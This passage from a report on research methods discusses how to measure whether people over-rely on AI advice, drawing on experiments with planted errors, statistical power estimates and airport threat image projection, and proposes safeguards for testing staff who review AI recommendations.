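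### Experiments that test whether a result transfers

To isolate the effect of stakes, researchers have to keep everything else the same, as Marcoccia and colleagues did in their film quiz. A study could compare more levels of stakes, including several amounts of money and harm to an imaginary person. If people followed wrong advice less often each time the real stakes rose, researchers could reasonably expect them to follow it even less at higher stakes, although no experiment could test this with a real death.

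Testing the effect of realism requires a different design, because realism may change how willing people are to follow advice in general or how well they tell good advice from bad. Researchers can separate these effects by randomly varying both the setting and the quality of the advice. Suppose that people at a screen follow 80% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice. If a convincing physical setting raises these rates to 95% and 55%, people have become more compliant overall. If it raises only the rate for wrong advice, to 70%, they have become worse at spotting errors. With only wrong advice, researchers would see an increase in both cases and couldn't distinguish between them.

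An experiment also needs a situation in which some people follow the machine and others don't. In the main experiment with the staged fire, everyone followed the robot. A pilot study can help researchers find such a situation.

Testing several tasks matters because results can vary widely between them. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects overall, but the share ranged from 8% on one programming task to 75% on another. Two studies that each used only one of those tasks would have reached opposite conclusions. Researchers can estimate how much the result depends on the task by drawing several tasks at random from a record of real work, but not by adding participants to a single task.

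The size of the AI's errors also matters. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. However, they rarely changed their own ratings, so missing an error did not necessarily mean acting on it. Researchers need to record both whether people miss an error and whether they act on it.

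The most direct test of transfer is to measure the same people in a simulation and at work, as researchers have done with radiologists reading mammograms without AI. Comparing average rates of over-reliance in the two settings would show whether the simulation has absolute validity, and correlating individuals' rates would show whether it identifies the people who most need help.

Such a study needs many decisions from each person, both in simulation and in practice. Suppose people's true rates of following wrong advice average 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If each person receives six pieces of wrong advice in each setting, chance accounts for most of the differences in their measured rates. Even if each person's true rate were the same in both settings, the expected correlation between the measured rates would be only about 0.37. With 30 pieces of wrong advice in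 each setting, it would be about 0.75.

The simulation should also present advice the way the workplace does. Only four of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed showed the case and the advice together from the start. Researchers could randomly assign people to see the advice with the case or only after giving their own answer, and measure how much answering first reduces over-reliance.

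### Learning from a deployed system's own mistakes

Researchers can study the errors a system makes naturally instead of planting them. They need to know what the machine recommended, what the person did and what the right answer was, even when the person rejected the advice. If people follow wrong advice about half the time, estimating that rate to within five percentage points would take about 385 pieces of wrong advice. A machine that errs 2% of the time would produce that many in about 19,000 cases, and experts would then have to find them.

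Researchers can find errors faster by selecting cases in which the AI has low confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such questions, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them. People who saw its output adopted the wrong answers more than half the time. But mistakes an AI makes with high confidence could be harder or easier to spot, so researchers should also review a random sample of ordinary cases and reweight the results.

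People may also make the same mistakes without the machine. The hidden alerts at the Kenyan clinics suggest a way to partly account for this. Suppose that 65% of clinicians who see a particular kind of wrong advice follow it, and 40% of those who can't see it make the same decision. If clinicians were randomly assigned to see the advice or not, the advice caused the wrong decision in 25% of cases, not 65%. This comparison measures the harm from errors the machine makes on its own, so no one has to deliberately mislead a clinician.

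### Planting fictional threats at airports

Airport security offers a model for controlled tests during real work. Bombs and guns are so rare in passengers' bags that screeners get little practice at finding them and almost no feedback. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener reports the weapon, the software reveals that the image had been inserted.

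*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners usually detect 80% to 90% of these images. At many airports, European Union rules require screeners who fall below a minimum rate to take extra training and pass a test before returning to work.

The researchers asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the images from one airport. After correcting for how they chose the images, they found that 34% looked unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. When the weapon was among loose items in a tray, 65% of images looked unrealistic, compared with 8% when it was inside a bag.

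Unrealistic weapons should be easier to find, so the detection rate probably overstates how many real weapons screeners would catch. The rate is more useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more fictional threats at work also do better on a certification test. In the terms used for driving simulators, the method has some relative validity but probably not absolute validity.

The fictional threats may also improve detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection was higher at airports that had adopted the system than at those that hadn't. In one of their own experiments, students looked for rare letters on a screen. Students found 74% of the targets in the ordinary trials when the researchers added extra trials that always contained a target, and 69% when they didn't.

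This benefit depended on the extra targets resembling the real ones. In another experiment, students searched for two letters, but the extra trials contained only one of them, and the students got no better at finding the other. An airport that mostly inserts guns might do little to help its screeners find an unfamiliar kind of bomb. However, the letters were much simpler than baggage. Outsiders also can't easily check how well the airport system works, because its performance data are classified.

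Inserting fictional threats also changes how vigilant airport screeners are, because it makes threats seem more common. The detection rate therefore doesn't show how vigilant they would be without the programme. Operators could estimate this by randomly assigning screeners different numbers of fictional threats and measuring how detection changes as the number approaches zero.

### Where similar tests of AI advice would be safe

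Threat image projection tests how well screeners search on their own, not how they respond to a machine's advice. To test over-reliance, an airport with software that marks suspicious objects could insert fictional weapons and leave some of them unmarked. Suppose screeners find 85% of fictional weapons without the software, 95% when the software marks the weapon and 65% when the software is running but leaves the weapon unmarked. Relying on the software would have lowered their detection rate by 20 percentage points for the weapons it missed.

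The same approach could work wherever staff review cases one at a time and the organisation can stop a planted case from having any consequences.

| Work | Possible test | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Baggage screening | fictional weapon that the software leaves unmarked | software still marks real objects as usual |
| Fraud review | closed purchase with a misleading fraud score | the decision can't affect a customer |
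| Software review | flawed code that an AI reviewer has approved | the code can't reach users |
| Mammogram reading | old scan of a known cancer that the AI labels healthy | the result can't enter a patient's record |

Staff should agree to the programme in advance without knowing which cases are tests, and should be told that a case was a test as soon as they have decided it. Telling them earlier would remove their reason to check the advice, and telling them much later might lead them to repeat a mistake with a real case or lose trust in advice that was usually good.

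The mammogram test needs the most care of the four. If five in 1,000 women screened have cancer, adding 20 old scans with cancer to every 1,000 new ones makes the disease appear almost five times as common. Radiologists might find more real cancers as a result, but they might also call back more healthy women. False alarms did not increase in Becker's experiments, but they were so rare in those simple searches that this is little reassurance. Reading the added scans also takes time that radiologists could spend on real patients.

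Planted advice is unsafe when people act on it before anyone can intervene, or when it concerns someone who needs help immediately. Even a fictional patient in a busy emergency department could delay treatment for a real one. A driver who receives a false instruction on a public road could crash before learning it was a test.

Inserting fictional tracks is especially dangerous in air defence, where a false missile track led to the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003. Researchers should insert them only into equipment that can't fire.
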